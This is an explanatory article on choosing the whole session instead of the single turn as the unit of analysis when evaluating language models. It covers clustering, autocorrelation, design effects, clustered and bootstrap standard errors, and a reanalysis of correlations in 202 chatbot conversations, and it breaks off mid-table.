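# The whole session as the unit of analysis in evaluating language models

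## What a session is and why its turns are not independent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Evaluators score those continuations, for example on correctness or on whether they would help somebody do harm, and report the average with a margin of error. That margin depends on how many independent observations went into the average. Two thousand graded replies from separate conversations are a large sample, but two thousand from the same hundred conversations are effectively a smaller one, and an evaluator can work out roughly how much smaller.

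The unit of analysis is whatever the evaluator counts as one independent observation when computing uncertainty. For chatbots, and for agents (models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter), the two main candidates are the turn and the session. A turn is one message from a user, or from an agent's environment, together with the model's reply. A session is all the turns that share one continuous context, whether in a conversation or an agent run. The context is the text available to the model when it generates a reply. A session has a fresh context if its context contains no earlier items or replies at the start.

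### How a reply turns into input

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same procedure continues across turns. The reply stays in the text, the user's next message is added after it, and the model generates its next reply from all of that text.

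Write q₁, q₂, … for the incoming messages and r₁, r₂, … for the replies. In the notation of *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026), the model predicts the reply at turn t from the current message and the entire dialogue before it:

P(r_t | q₁, r₁, …, q_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, q_t)

The terms r₁ to r_{t−1} are the model's own earlier output.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Using the Messages API* that its interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program has to send the full conversation history with every request. In Anthropic's example, the first request contains a two-word greeting and comes to 12 tokens. The second comes to 30 because it contains the greeting, the reply and a new question. OpenAI describes its text generation requests as "independent and stateless". Here "independent" means that the server may treat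 each request separately, although the requests contain much of the same text.

A developer can also write the earlier replies in a request by hand, and the model will continue from words it never produced. This lets experimenters change one early reply and see how it affects the later ones.

The context can also hold less than the full transcript. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some older Claude models lose their earlier reasoning text between turns, while newer ones keep it by default. In very long sessions, the server may replace early parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. None of this makes the turns independent, because a summary of a bad start is still partly shaped by it.

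How strongly a reply depends on the history has to be measured, and sometimes the dependence is weak. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses real multi-turn conversations to compare replies generated with the full history and with a reduced one. The replies generated with the reduced history are often about as good, partly because many follow-up messages contain enough instruction to stand alone. This is decent evidence against assuming that every turn depends heavily on every earlier one. Turns still can't be counted as independent observations, though, because they may share a user, a topic and a level of difficulty, which can make them similar even when neither influenced the other.

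### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists faced this problem long before anyone evaluated chatbots. Hurlbert (1984) gave it its current name, pseudoreplication, in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Pseudoreplication is testing for a treatment effect as if each treatment had several independent units, when it has only several measurements of one unit, or several units that depend on each other.

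In Hurlbert's example, a herbicide has no effect on beetles. An experimenter splits a field into two halves that look the same but differ slightly, with 52 beetles per square metre in one and 50 in the other. The experimenter sprays one half, counts beetles in sample squares on each side, and runs a standard significance test at the 5% level. The test gives a false positive 6% of the time with 3 squares per side, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300. Adding squares makes the error more likely because they measure more precisely the difference that existed between the halves before spraying. If the experimenter instead scatters many small plots across the field and sprays a random half of them, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

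An evaluator might want to know whether a new system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) makes a model more prone to flattery. The evaluator runs one 300-turn session with the old prompt and one with the new, then compares the two sets of 300 scores. This design has the same problem as the split field. The two sessions would have differed somewhat even under the same prompt, and with enough turns a statistical test will detect that difference.

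Hurlbert uses the term temporal pseudoreplication for treating successive measurements of one unit as separate replicates, which is the closest match to scoring a chat turn by turn. Taking many measurements of a unit is fine and makes the estimate for that unit more precise, but it doesn't add units. Hurlbert's preferred remedy is simply to average each unit's measurements into one number and test those averages. Some benchmark builders have followed this advice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites Hurlbert in choosing the test scenario as its unit rather than the single response.

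### Clustering, autocorrelation and path dependence

"The turns are not independent" can mean three different things, and they call for different responses.

Clustering means that sessions differ in their average error rate. For example, a user who asks hard questions will get more errors than one who asks easy questions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models 64 times on each of a set of questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need tools and several steps. The runs were separate, so no run's text was in another's context. Yet differences between questions accounted for between 30% and 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the difficulty level. The clusters here are questions rather than sessions, but results within a session can likewise be strongly correlated even if no turn influences another.

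Autocorrelation means that neighbouring turns are more alike than distant turns of the same session. The usual measure is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a score at one turn and the same score at the turn before. A conversation that moves gradually from cooking to tax law will show autocorrelation. A quick way to distinguish it from clustering is to shuffle the turns within each session, which removes the autocorrelation but preserves the differences between sessions.

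People easily mistake clustering for autocorrelation in pooled data. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 real conversations. They looked at how often users asked for evidence or disputed an answer, which they call scrutiny. In the raw sequence, scrutiny at one turn seems to bring more scrutiny at the next. Most of that apparent persistence goes away once the analysis deals separately with differences between conversations and with the order of responses. Some conversations are just full of scrutiny. (A language model did the labelling and had the recent conversation in front of it, so some of the remaining persistence could come from the labeller.)

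*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller corpus. Across 202 chatbot conversations, differences between conversations accounted for 40.3% of the variation in a label for manipulative replies. Serial dependence alone, at about the strength typical for that label, would produce a share of only 3.5%. The gap is wide, but Schessl describes the comparison as illustrative, not as an estimate of a variance component, and all the conversations came from four users.

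Path dependence means that which of several possible early events occurs affects what comes later. For example, a model may guess wrongly at turn 2 what the user wants and then build on that guess. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) sorts the errors in multi-turn conversations by origin and traces 70% to 90% of them to the model's previous replies, which were either wrong or misleading for what followed. That analysis covers only problems that the model handled well when it got all the information at once, so other errors may well have a different mix of causes.

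Path dependence is the hardest of the three to establish, because it can produce exactly the same patterns as clustering. Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, starts with one red and one black ball. Each draw takes a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. A few early reds make later reds more likely, so some urns drift towards mostly red and others towards mostly black. Now suppose someone picks a coin at random from a pile in which each coin has its own fixed chance of heads, with all chances from 0 to 1 equally common, and tosses it repeatedly. Any given sequence of reds and blacks from the urn has exactly the same probability as the matching sequence of heads and tails from the coin. Finished sequences alone therefore cannot show whether they came from a path-dependent process like the urn or from clustering, as with the coins.

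Changing an early step can show whether later steps depend on it. Changing the colour of the first ball added to an urn shifts the later draws, whereas turning over the first coin toss has no effect on later tosses. Real transcripts contain more evidence than a sequence of colours, but the same logic applies. The convincing way to show path dependence in a session is to edit an early reply and rerun what follows.

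### What clustering costs

The standard measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)* gives the usual definition, the variance between clusters divided by the total variance:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC of 0 means that two turns from one session are no more alike than two turns from different sessions. An ICC of 1 means that all turns in a session have the same score, so a second turn adds no information to the first. In the agent literature, Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as desirable because it means that an agent behaves consistently on repeated runs of the same question. A high ICC is a problem, however, for anyone who wants to count turns as observations, because each extra turn adds little information.

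The price of clustering follows from a short calculation. Suppose each session has m turns, each score has variance σ², and any two turns of a session have correlation ICC. The variance of the session's total contains m variances of σ², plus m(m − 1) covariances of ICC × σ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the session's mean:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Without clustering, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of turns by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

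An evaluation with 100 sessions of 20 turns each and an ICC of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so its 2,000 turns carry as much information as about 299 independent ones. If the measured error rate is 25%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.9 percentage points when the turns are treated as independent, and about ±4.9 after correcting for the design effect. A 4-point difference from a known baseline rate would exceed the first margin but not the second.

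The value 0.3 illustrates the arithmetic and is not meant to be typical. In classroom research, where the method is routine, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0.00 and 0.20. Even a small ICC can produce a substantial design effect when clusters are large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with 20 learners per group, in which an ICC of only 0.05 produces a design effect of 1.95.

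Making sessions longer is an inefficient way to increase precision. As m grows, the effective number of observations per session approaches a ceiling of 1/ICC. With an ICC of 0.3, that ceiling is 3.3, so lengthening the 100 sessions from 20 turns to 200 uses ten times as many turns but raises the effective sample size only from 299 to 329. Dividing the original 2,000 turns into 200 sessions of 10 turns raises it to 541. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly recommend that, under a fixed budget, evaluators test more questions before repeating any question more often.

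Unequal session lengths make the problem worse. When every turn counts equally, the m in the formula should be the sum of squared lengths divided by the sum of lengths, which gives long sessions extra weight. For one session of 10 turns and one of 90, m is 82, while the plain average is 50. In Schessl's corpus, the lengths range from 5 to 507 pairs of turns, so the plain average would understate the problem. Clustered standard errors avoid this problem by estimating the variance from the session totals without assuming one common ICC. Mixed models include a separate level for each session.

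When harm is rare, a clean result can mislead even more than a narrow margin of error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many harmless results it takes to certify a model as safe. If the true harm rate is 1%, 299 harmless replies keep the chance of a false all-clear below 5%. Kaur notes that this requires the trials to be approximately independent. Suppose an evaluator collects 300 turns from 15 sessions of 20 turns each, and that harm occurs in only one in 20 sessions on average, where a fifth of the replies are harmful. The overall harm rate is still 1%, but the chance that all 300 turns are harmless is now about 47%, because the sample may well include none of the sessions where harm occurs.

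### What autocorrelation costs

For a single long series the calculation is different, because the resemblance fades with distance. In the simplest model, turns one step apart have correlation ρ, turns two steps apart ρ², three steps apart ρ³, and so on. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor of 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …), which adds up to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for a long series. So the effective sample size for the mean of n turns is

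n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With 200 turns and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 × 0.5/1.5, or about 67. At ρ = 0.9 it is about 11. If ρ is negative, a high score tends to be followed by a low one, and the mean is more precise than it would be with independent scores. The formula assumes that the series has no trend and that its correlations decay geometrically. It is also meant for the mean of a single series. For a correlation between two series, the proper correction depends on the persistence of both, and Schessl uses the same expression only as a limiting case.

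The effective sample size has no ceiling under this formula. Four times as many turns give four times the effective sample, 267 instead of 67. This seems less severe than clustering, but all 67 effective observations measure the long-run level of a single session. After 200 turns with one user, an evaluator has a fairly good measurement of that session but only one observation of how the model behaves with users in general.

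### Which average

Everything so far concerns the margin of error. The choice of unit also changes the number that the margin surrounds.

If one session has 10 turns and no errors, and another has 90 turns with errors in 45 of them, the turn-weighted error rate is 45 out of 100, or 45%. The session-weighted rate is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. Both calculations are correct. The turn-weighted rate is the share of all replies that contain an error, which matters to an operator estimating the total number of mistakes. The session-weighted rate is the average error rate per conversation, which is closer to what a randomly chosen user should expect.

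Hurlbert gives a made-up example about the sex ratio of voles, in which one of two plots under the same treatment supplies 227 of the 252 animals. Pooling the animals puts the share of males at 44%, while weighting the plots equally gives 51.5%. Hurlbert rejects the pooled figure outright because a plot with more animals is no better a guide to the treatment, and warns that redefining the unit changes the hypothesis under test. That is right for a field experiment with plots as units. In a model evaluation, however, the turn-weighted average can be what someone wants to know, as long as its margin of error doesn't treat the turns as independent. Schessl points out that resampling whole sessions corrects the margin of error without changing the pooled estimate, which still gives long conversations more weight.

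The turn-weighted and session-weighted error rates agree when session length is unrelated to errors, but often it is related. Some users may stay for 90 turns because the model keeps getting something wrong, which pushes the turn-weighted rate above the session-weighted one. Others may give up after three turns for the same reason, which pushes the turn-weighted rate below.

An evaluation can also score each session by a single outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The 90-turn session might therefore count as a complete success, if the agent caught and fixed all 45 of its errors, and the faultless 10-turn session might count as a failure, if it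 stopped before the job was done. We can't infer either outcome from the 45% or 25% figures. With one outcome per session, there are no turns to pool, and the sample size is at most the number of sessions. The effective sample size can be smaller, because repeated runs of the same task are separate sessions but cluster by task, as the GAIA runs did.

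## How single-prompt benchmarks handle related questions

Most benchmarks stop turns from influencing each other by ending every session after one turn. The evaluation program opens a fresh context for each question, enters the question with any accompanying instructions, and scores the reply. The result is the average of these scores. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 14,042 questions, so a full run consists of 14,042 one-turn sessions.

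Asking each question in a separate conversation has several advantages. A wrong answer to question 7 can't affect question 8, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. Many items can run at the same time, and a researcher who doubts one result can rerun that item alone. Separate questions also cost less to run, because asking 20 questions in one conversation means sending the model at least ten times as much text, since each request repeats everything before it. Two models can also take exactly the same test, down to the last character of each prompt, which isn't possible in a conversation once their first replies differ.

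When a model answers each question in a fresh context, its earlier answers can't affect later ones. The questions can still be clustered, since several may be about the same newspaper article. The methods benchmark builders use for such clusters are therefore a useful baseline for analyzing sessions.

### Error bars for an average

Much of current practice starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, because the evaluator usually wants to know about a skill and not about these particular questions. The score on question i has two parts:

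s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the model would get on that question over endless attempts, and ε_i is the luck of one attempt. With n independent questions and an average score s̄, the standard error of the average is

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

which for right-or-wrong scoring is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A model that gets 75% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points and a margin of ±2.7.

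When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference in their scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and pairing the scores this way removes the shared difficulty. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The practical gain varies. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared questions and found that pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. The number of significant differences between models was 5 out of 15 both with and without pairing.

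Miller also calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. (This figure contains an arithmetic error. The stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the paired differences, not 1/9, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions.) The calculation assumes there is no randomness in the answers. With one randomly sampled answer per question and the same spread of difficulty, the requirement rises to about 3,600.

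### Questions that share a passage

DROP is a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions on each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss more than one of them, so the naive standard error is too small. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions that belong together:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)

The index c runs over passages, and i and j run over pairs of different questions on the same passage. A product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If questions on the same passage are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel, leaving approximately the naive standard error.

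The formula adds up the deviations within each passage, squares each passage's total, sums the squares and divides by n². Suppose there are 50 passages with 10 questions each, and the model gets every question right on half the passages and every question wrong on the other half. Each passage's deviations add up to +5 or −5, so the sum of squares is 50 × 25 = 1,250. Dividing by 500² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from the naive formula. The corrected figure equals the standard error for 50 independent observations, as it should with an ICC of 1.

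Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. RACE-H is another reading test, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

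Accounting for related questions increases DROP's margin of error from ±0.9 points to ±2.6, so its 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H's margin of error hardly changes, partly because the benchmark has only three or four questions per passage. MGSM's clusters all have ten members, so the design effect formula applies directly and implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.28.

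Few evaluators seem to make such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Asking the same question again

Evaluators often ask each question several times, since a model can answer differently each time. These repeated answers also form a cluster. Suppose the model answers each of n questions ten times, and each question's chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true variance of the average score is 0.1/n, but treating all 10n answers as independent gives 0.025/n, which makes the margin of error half as wide as it should be.

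Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question first, then computing the standard error from the n averages. In the same example, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions are in the benchmark, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

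GYROval, the test of cultural values, is an extreme case. Didenko and colleagues put 225 scenarios to twenty models, 30 or 50 times each. They set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable next token, so the repeats are nearly identical. The median intraclass correlation among answers to the same scenario was 0.985. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but the effective sample size was only 214 to 296. Treating 30 repeats as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Didenko and colleagues instead use the repeats to report a rate of agreement, which is about all that such similar answers can show.

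Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get rid of noise. In the evenly spread example above, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and asking each question repeatedly can't reduce it.

### When the benchmark is small

All the margins so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many newer benchmarks are too small for this, such as a set of 15 competition maths problems and a benchmark of 75 machine-learning contests. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% interval contains the true score 92.5% of the time. This small shortfall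 grows with fewer questions, and the intervals become absurd when scores are near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, while a Wilson interval, an old alternative for proportions, runs from about 84% to 100%.

One simulation of related questions draws a model's overall accuracy θ at random between 0 and 1, along with a number d that controls how much accuracy varies between passages. Each passage gets its own accuracy from a distribution centred on θ, and each answer about that passage is correct with that probability. The correlation between two answers on the same passage is 1/(d + 1), so a small d means strong clustering. When the dataset is small, neither the naive confidence interval nor Miller's clustered one contains θ as often as it should.

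The paper's Bayesian alternative uses the same model to infer θ and d from the observed answers. It draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and d, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers on each passage, and computes the interval from the weighted values of θ. This was the only method in the clustered test with the right coverage at every sample size.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation draws θ and d from the same distributions that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. But Bowyer and colleagues also generate data from other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally do no worse than the normal approximation and often do better. They accept that the usual formulas work with thousands of questions, so their disagreement with Miller is mostly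 about small benchmarks. Session datasets are small in this sense more often than the number of turns suggests, since an evaluation with 2,000 turns from 30 sessions has only 30 clusters.

### How many leaderboard gaps are real

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that packages these methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyses a published table of nine models' MMLU scores, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. Nine models make 36 pairs, and if none of the models differed, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nearly two false positives on average. Chandrahas therefore applies Holm's correction, which tightens the thresholds to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

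After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. These gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, narrowly miss significance, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Each would have been significant if tested alone. The 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, is about 2.2 standard errors wide. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of making many comparisons at once, and provides little evidence about clustering.

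Chandrahas had only the average scores, not the answers to individual questions, so could not pair the models. Pairing would probably make the test more sensitive, which is why Chandrahas calls three an upper bound. But the bound holds only if the questions are otherwise independent. Clustering within subjects could widen the margins again, and average scores contain no information about that. Mandujano Reyes had the individual answers for six models, and correcting for multiple comparisons reduced the number of significant pairs from five to three.

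### What economists learned about clusters

Miller takes the clustered standard error from the social sciences. Economists had often combined data on individual workers with state-level data, for example to estimate how local conditions affect wages. *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables* (Moulton, 1990) showed that treating workers from the same state as independent can make standard errors far too small and produce spurious effects. Thousands of workers in 50 states provide only 50 values of a state-level variable, much as thousands of turns in 50 sessions provide only 50 assignments of a system prompt.

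A later experiment is even closer to session data, because its observations are ordered in time. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, used data on women's wages in 50 American states over 21 years to test whether imaginary laws had changed wages. They randomly chose half the states and a starting year for each law. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect about 5% of the time.

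The ordinary test found an effect 67.5% of the time. Clustering women from the same state and year lowered this only to 44%, because a state with high wages in one year tends to have high wages in the next. Treating each state's entire 21-year history as a single cluster lowered the rate to 6.3%.

They also modeled the dependence over time directly, with a single lag-1 autocorrelation, and still got false positives 24% of the time. Short series lead to underestimates of the autocorrelation, and the wage data's correlations decayed more slowly than the model assumes. The correlations were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.33 at one, two and three years, whereas geometric decay from 0.51 would give 0.26 at two years and 0.13 at three. Anyone who uses (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to correct for dependence between a session's turns runs the same risk.

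If sessions correspond to states and turns to years, the relevant figure is the middle one, 44%. An evaluator who grades every reply on five criteria and clusters the grades by reply has solved only the smaller part of the problem, and must cluster them by whole session to solve the rest.

Clustering at the highest available level isn't always right, though. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision depends on how the data were produced, and that correlation within groups is not enough to settle it. Researchers should cluster if they sampled groups first and then units within them, or assigned the treatment to groups. Otherwise they should not, even if clustering would change the standard errors.

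Their demonstration uses a population of ten million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half. They randomly sample 1% of the units from the whole population and randomly assign the treatment to individual units. Ordinary 95% intervals contain the true average effect of zero 95% of the time. Clustered intervals are several times wider and almost always contain it. If the same 100 clusters were a random sample from 1,000, the clustered intervals would be correct. The two datasets could look identical, so choosing the correct intervals requires knowing how the data were sampled.

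Mandujano Reyes treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as random clusters. This makes sense if they represent a wider range of subjects. If the evaluator cares only about these 14 and the questions are a random sample within each, Abadie and colleagues' argument suggests not treating the subjects as clusters when calculating the margin of error.

The rule usually gives a clear answer for sessions. An evaluator who draws conversations from a log and scores all their turns has sampled clusters, and one who gives each session either the old or the new system prompt has assigned the treatment by cluster. Either is reason enough to cluster standard errors by session. An evaluator who scores one random turn from each of 2,000 conversations doesn't need the adjustment, because each session contributes only one observation.

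### From passages to sessions

The clustered formula also works well for sessions, provided they are numerous and independent of each other. It adds up the products for all pairs within a cluster without assuming which pairs are most alike, so it accounts for any extra similarity between neighbouring turns.

Mandujano Reyes recommends a mixed model for clustered data, including multi-turn conversations, but applying it to conversations needs more care. The mixed model adds the same random amount to every score in a cluster, which gives every pair of questions in it the same covariance. This fits questions on a shared passage, which are exchangeable because each has a fresh context and reordering them changes nothing. Turns in a conversation have an order and may be autocorrelated, so they are not exchangeable. Mandujano Reyes notes that the mixed model and Miller's formula can disagree when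 the correlations within a cluster are uneven, and suggests using the disagreement as a diagnostic.

A deeper problem is that one turn can influence another, which no standard error can fix. In Miller's equation, x_i depends on the question, and ε_i is random variation that affects only that answer. In a session, the reply becomes part of the next turn's input, so the ε of one turn becomes part of the x of the next. Abadie and colleagues assume there is no such influence, and they leave the complications of data over time to future work.

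Asking a model the same benchmark question ten times averages out the randomness in its answers. Generating turn 10 of a conversation ten times from the same recorded history averages out only the randomness in turn 10, because turns 1 to 9 stay fixed. To average over the variation in those earlier turns as well, the evaluator has to run the whole session again from the start each time.

Switching an instruction on and off at random from turn to turn also doesn't justify counting turns instead of sessions. An instruction at turn 3 shapes a reply that is still in the context at turn 4, so the turns without the instruction are no longer a clean comparison. When Bertrand and colleagues switched their imaginary laws on and off at random from year to year, the ordinary test had the correct false positive rate of 5% without clustering over time, but those laws had no effect that could last into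 the next year.

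## Testing turn-by-turn scores in 202 chatbot conversations

Researchers who study conversations often want to know whether two things measured at each turn are correlated, such as how manipulative a model's reply is and how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic. With thousands of turns, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant if every turn counts as an independent observation. Schessl tested 113 such correlations in real chatbot conversations, first treating each turn as independent and then resampling whole conversations. Almost half of the correlations that were significant under the first method were not significant under the second.

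Four German-speaking users supplied the 202 conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, which total 11,639 turns. A language model gave each turn three yes-or-no labels: one for manipulative replies, one for replies that redefine established terms, and one for what Schessl calls "emergent co-construction".

Schessl then computed 66 metrics by formula and tested each against up to three of the labels. Some are simple, such as the density of questions in the user's prompt. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, the distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring turns measures how much the meaning changed from one turn to the next.

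### Why some scores barely change between turns

The average lag-1 autocorrelation within a conversation ranges from −0.393 to 0.922 across the 66 metrics. Much of this range comes from how the metrics are built.

Toughness, the metric at the top, is a running total that Schessl names after a property of materials. At each turn it adds a measure of how well the type of prompt predicts the type of reply. The total at turn 50 is the total at turn 49 plus one small addition, so neighbouring values are nearly the same whatever happens in the conversation.

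Rolling averages have a similar problem. Two neighbouring 20-turn averages share 19 of their 20 values, so even if the underlying scores were independent, the averages would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95. For 5-turn averages it would be 0.8, which is close to the 0.761 for Schessl's 5-turn average of pronoun use.

The metrics at the bottom measure the change in a score from one turn to the next. An unusually high score at turn 10 makes the change from turn 9 large and positive and the change to turn 11 large and negative. Successive differences between independent scores therefore have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5. The metric with an autocorrelation of −0.393 is the change in a score whose own autocorrelation is only about 0.1.

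Smoothing a score can also strengthen its correlation with a label. The step length between neighbouring turns correlates with manipulation at 0.048. A weighted average that favours recent turns raises this to 0.093, but also raises the metric's autocorrelation from 0.091 to 0.653. An evaluator who smooths the scores and then treats the turns as independent gets a larger correlation and a more misleading margin of error.

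### The correction for two series

The one-series formula, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), doesn't suit a correlation, because the label may be much less persistent than the metric.

The correlation between a metric and a label is the average, across turns, of the product of their standardized values (each value minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation). Its precision therefore depends on how much these products resemble each other from turn to turn. If the metric and the label are unrelated, the correlation between neighbouring products is the metric's autocorrelation times the label's, so autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.3 give only 0.27.

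If both autocorrelations decay geometrically, the correlation between products two turns apart is 0.27², three turns apart 0.27³, and so on. The products behave like a single series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of ρxρy, where ρx belongs to the metric and ρy to the label. Putting this into the one-series formula gives

n_eff = n × (1 − ρxρy)/(1 + ρxρy)

In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) trace this formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett. Climate researchers still use it, for example in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*.

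In Schessl's worked example, a metric and a label correlate at r = 0.15 over 200 turns. Treating the turns as independent gives p = 0.034, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Correcting for autocorrelation reduces the effective sample size to about 117 and raises the p-value to 0.11. Autocorrelations of 0.75 for the metric and 0.35 for the label would produce this reduction. The correlation is still 0.15, but two unrelated series could plausibly show a correlation of that size by chance.

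If either series has no autocorrelation, the product is zero and the ordinary test needs no correction. Schessl checked this by simulating conversations in which the metric and the label were unrelated. When at least one series was serially independent, the ordinary test gave false positives between 4.7% and 5.7% of the time. When both were strongly persistent, the rate reached 70.6%.

In an example with real brain imaging data, Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's brain. About six correlations should have been significant by chance, but the ordinary test found 40. Their more general correction reduced this to three.

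Bartlett's formula assumes that the autocorrelations decay geometrically and that the two series are unrelated. The second assumption is reasonable when testing whether a correlation is zero. But Afyouni and colleagues show that corrections of this kind fail when the true correlation isn't zero, so the formula is less suitable for calculating an effect's margin of error.

### Resampling whole conversations

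Schessl's other correction, the cluster bootstrap, needs no formula for how the dependence decays. It estimates how much the correlation would vary if someone collected another set of conversations, using the existing ones as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the 202, with replacement. Some will appear two or more times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Pool all the turns of the drawn conversations, keeping each conversation complete.
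3. Compute the correlation between the metric and the label in the pooled turns.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and count how many of the resampled correlations lie on each side of zero. The p-value is twice the smaller share. (Adding one to both the count and the number of resamples keeps it from being exactly zero.)

For Toughness and the manipulation label, the p-value is 0.059, which corresponds to 58 of the 2,000 resampled correlations being zero or negative.

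The number of turns varies from draw to draw because the conversations differ in length. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, calls this unavoidable when clusters are unequal in size. It also recommends looking at the whole distribution of resampled estimates, which would show, for example, whether the result depends on how often one very long conversation was drawn.

Drawing whole conversations rather than individual turns preserves the order of the turns within each conversation and anything else those turns have in common. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain a related problem with shuffling the points of a time series. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled series correlate too weakly and the real correlation looks more unusual than it is.

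### From 65 associations to 35

Of the 113 tests, 67 were significant at the 5% level when Schessl treated the turns as independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among the significant results at or below 5%, left 65. Schessl then checked whether each of these kept a p-value below 0.05 under both Bartlett's formula and the cluster bootstrap. Of the 65, 35 did and 30 (46.2%) did not.

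One would expect the most autocorrelated metrics to fail and the others to pass, but four of the tests against the manipulation label show a different pattern:

| Metric | r | Metric's autocorrelation | Turns | Effective sample by formula | Bootstrap p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toughness (running total) | 0.186 | 0.922 | 11,395 | 6,260 | 0.059 |
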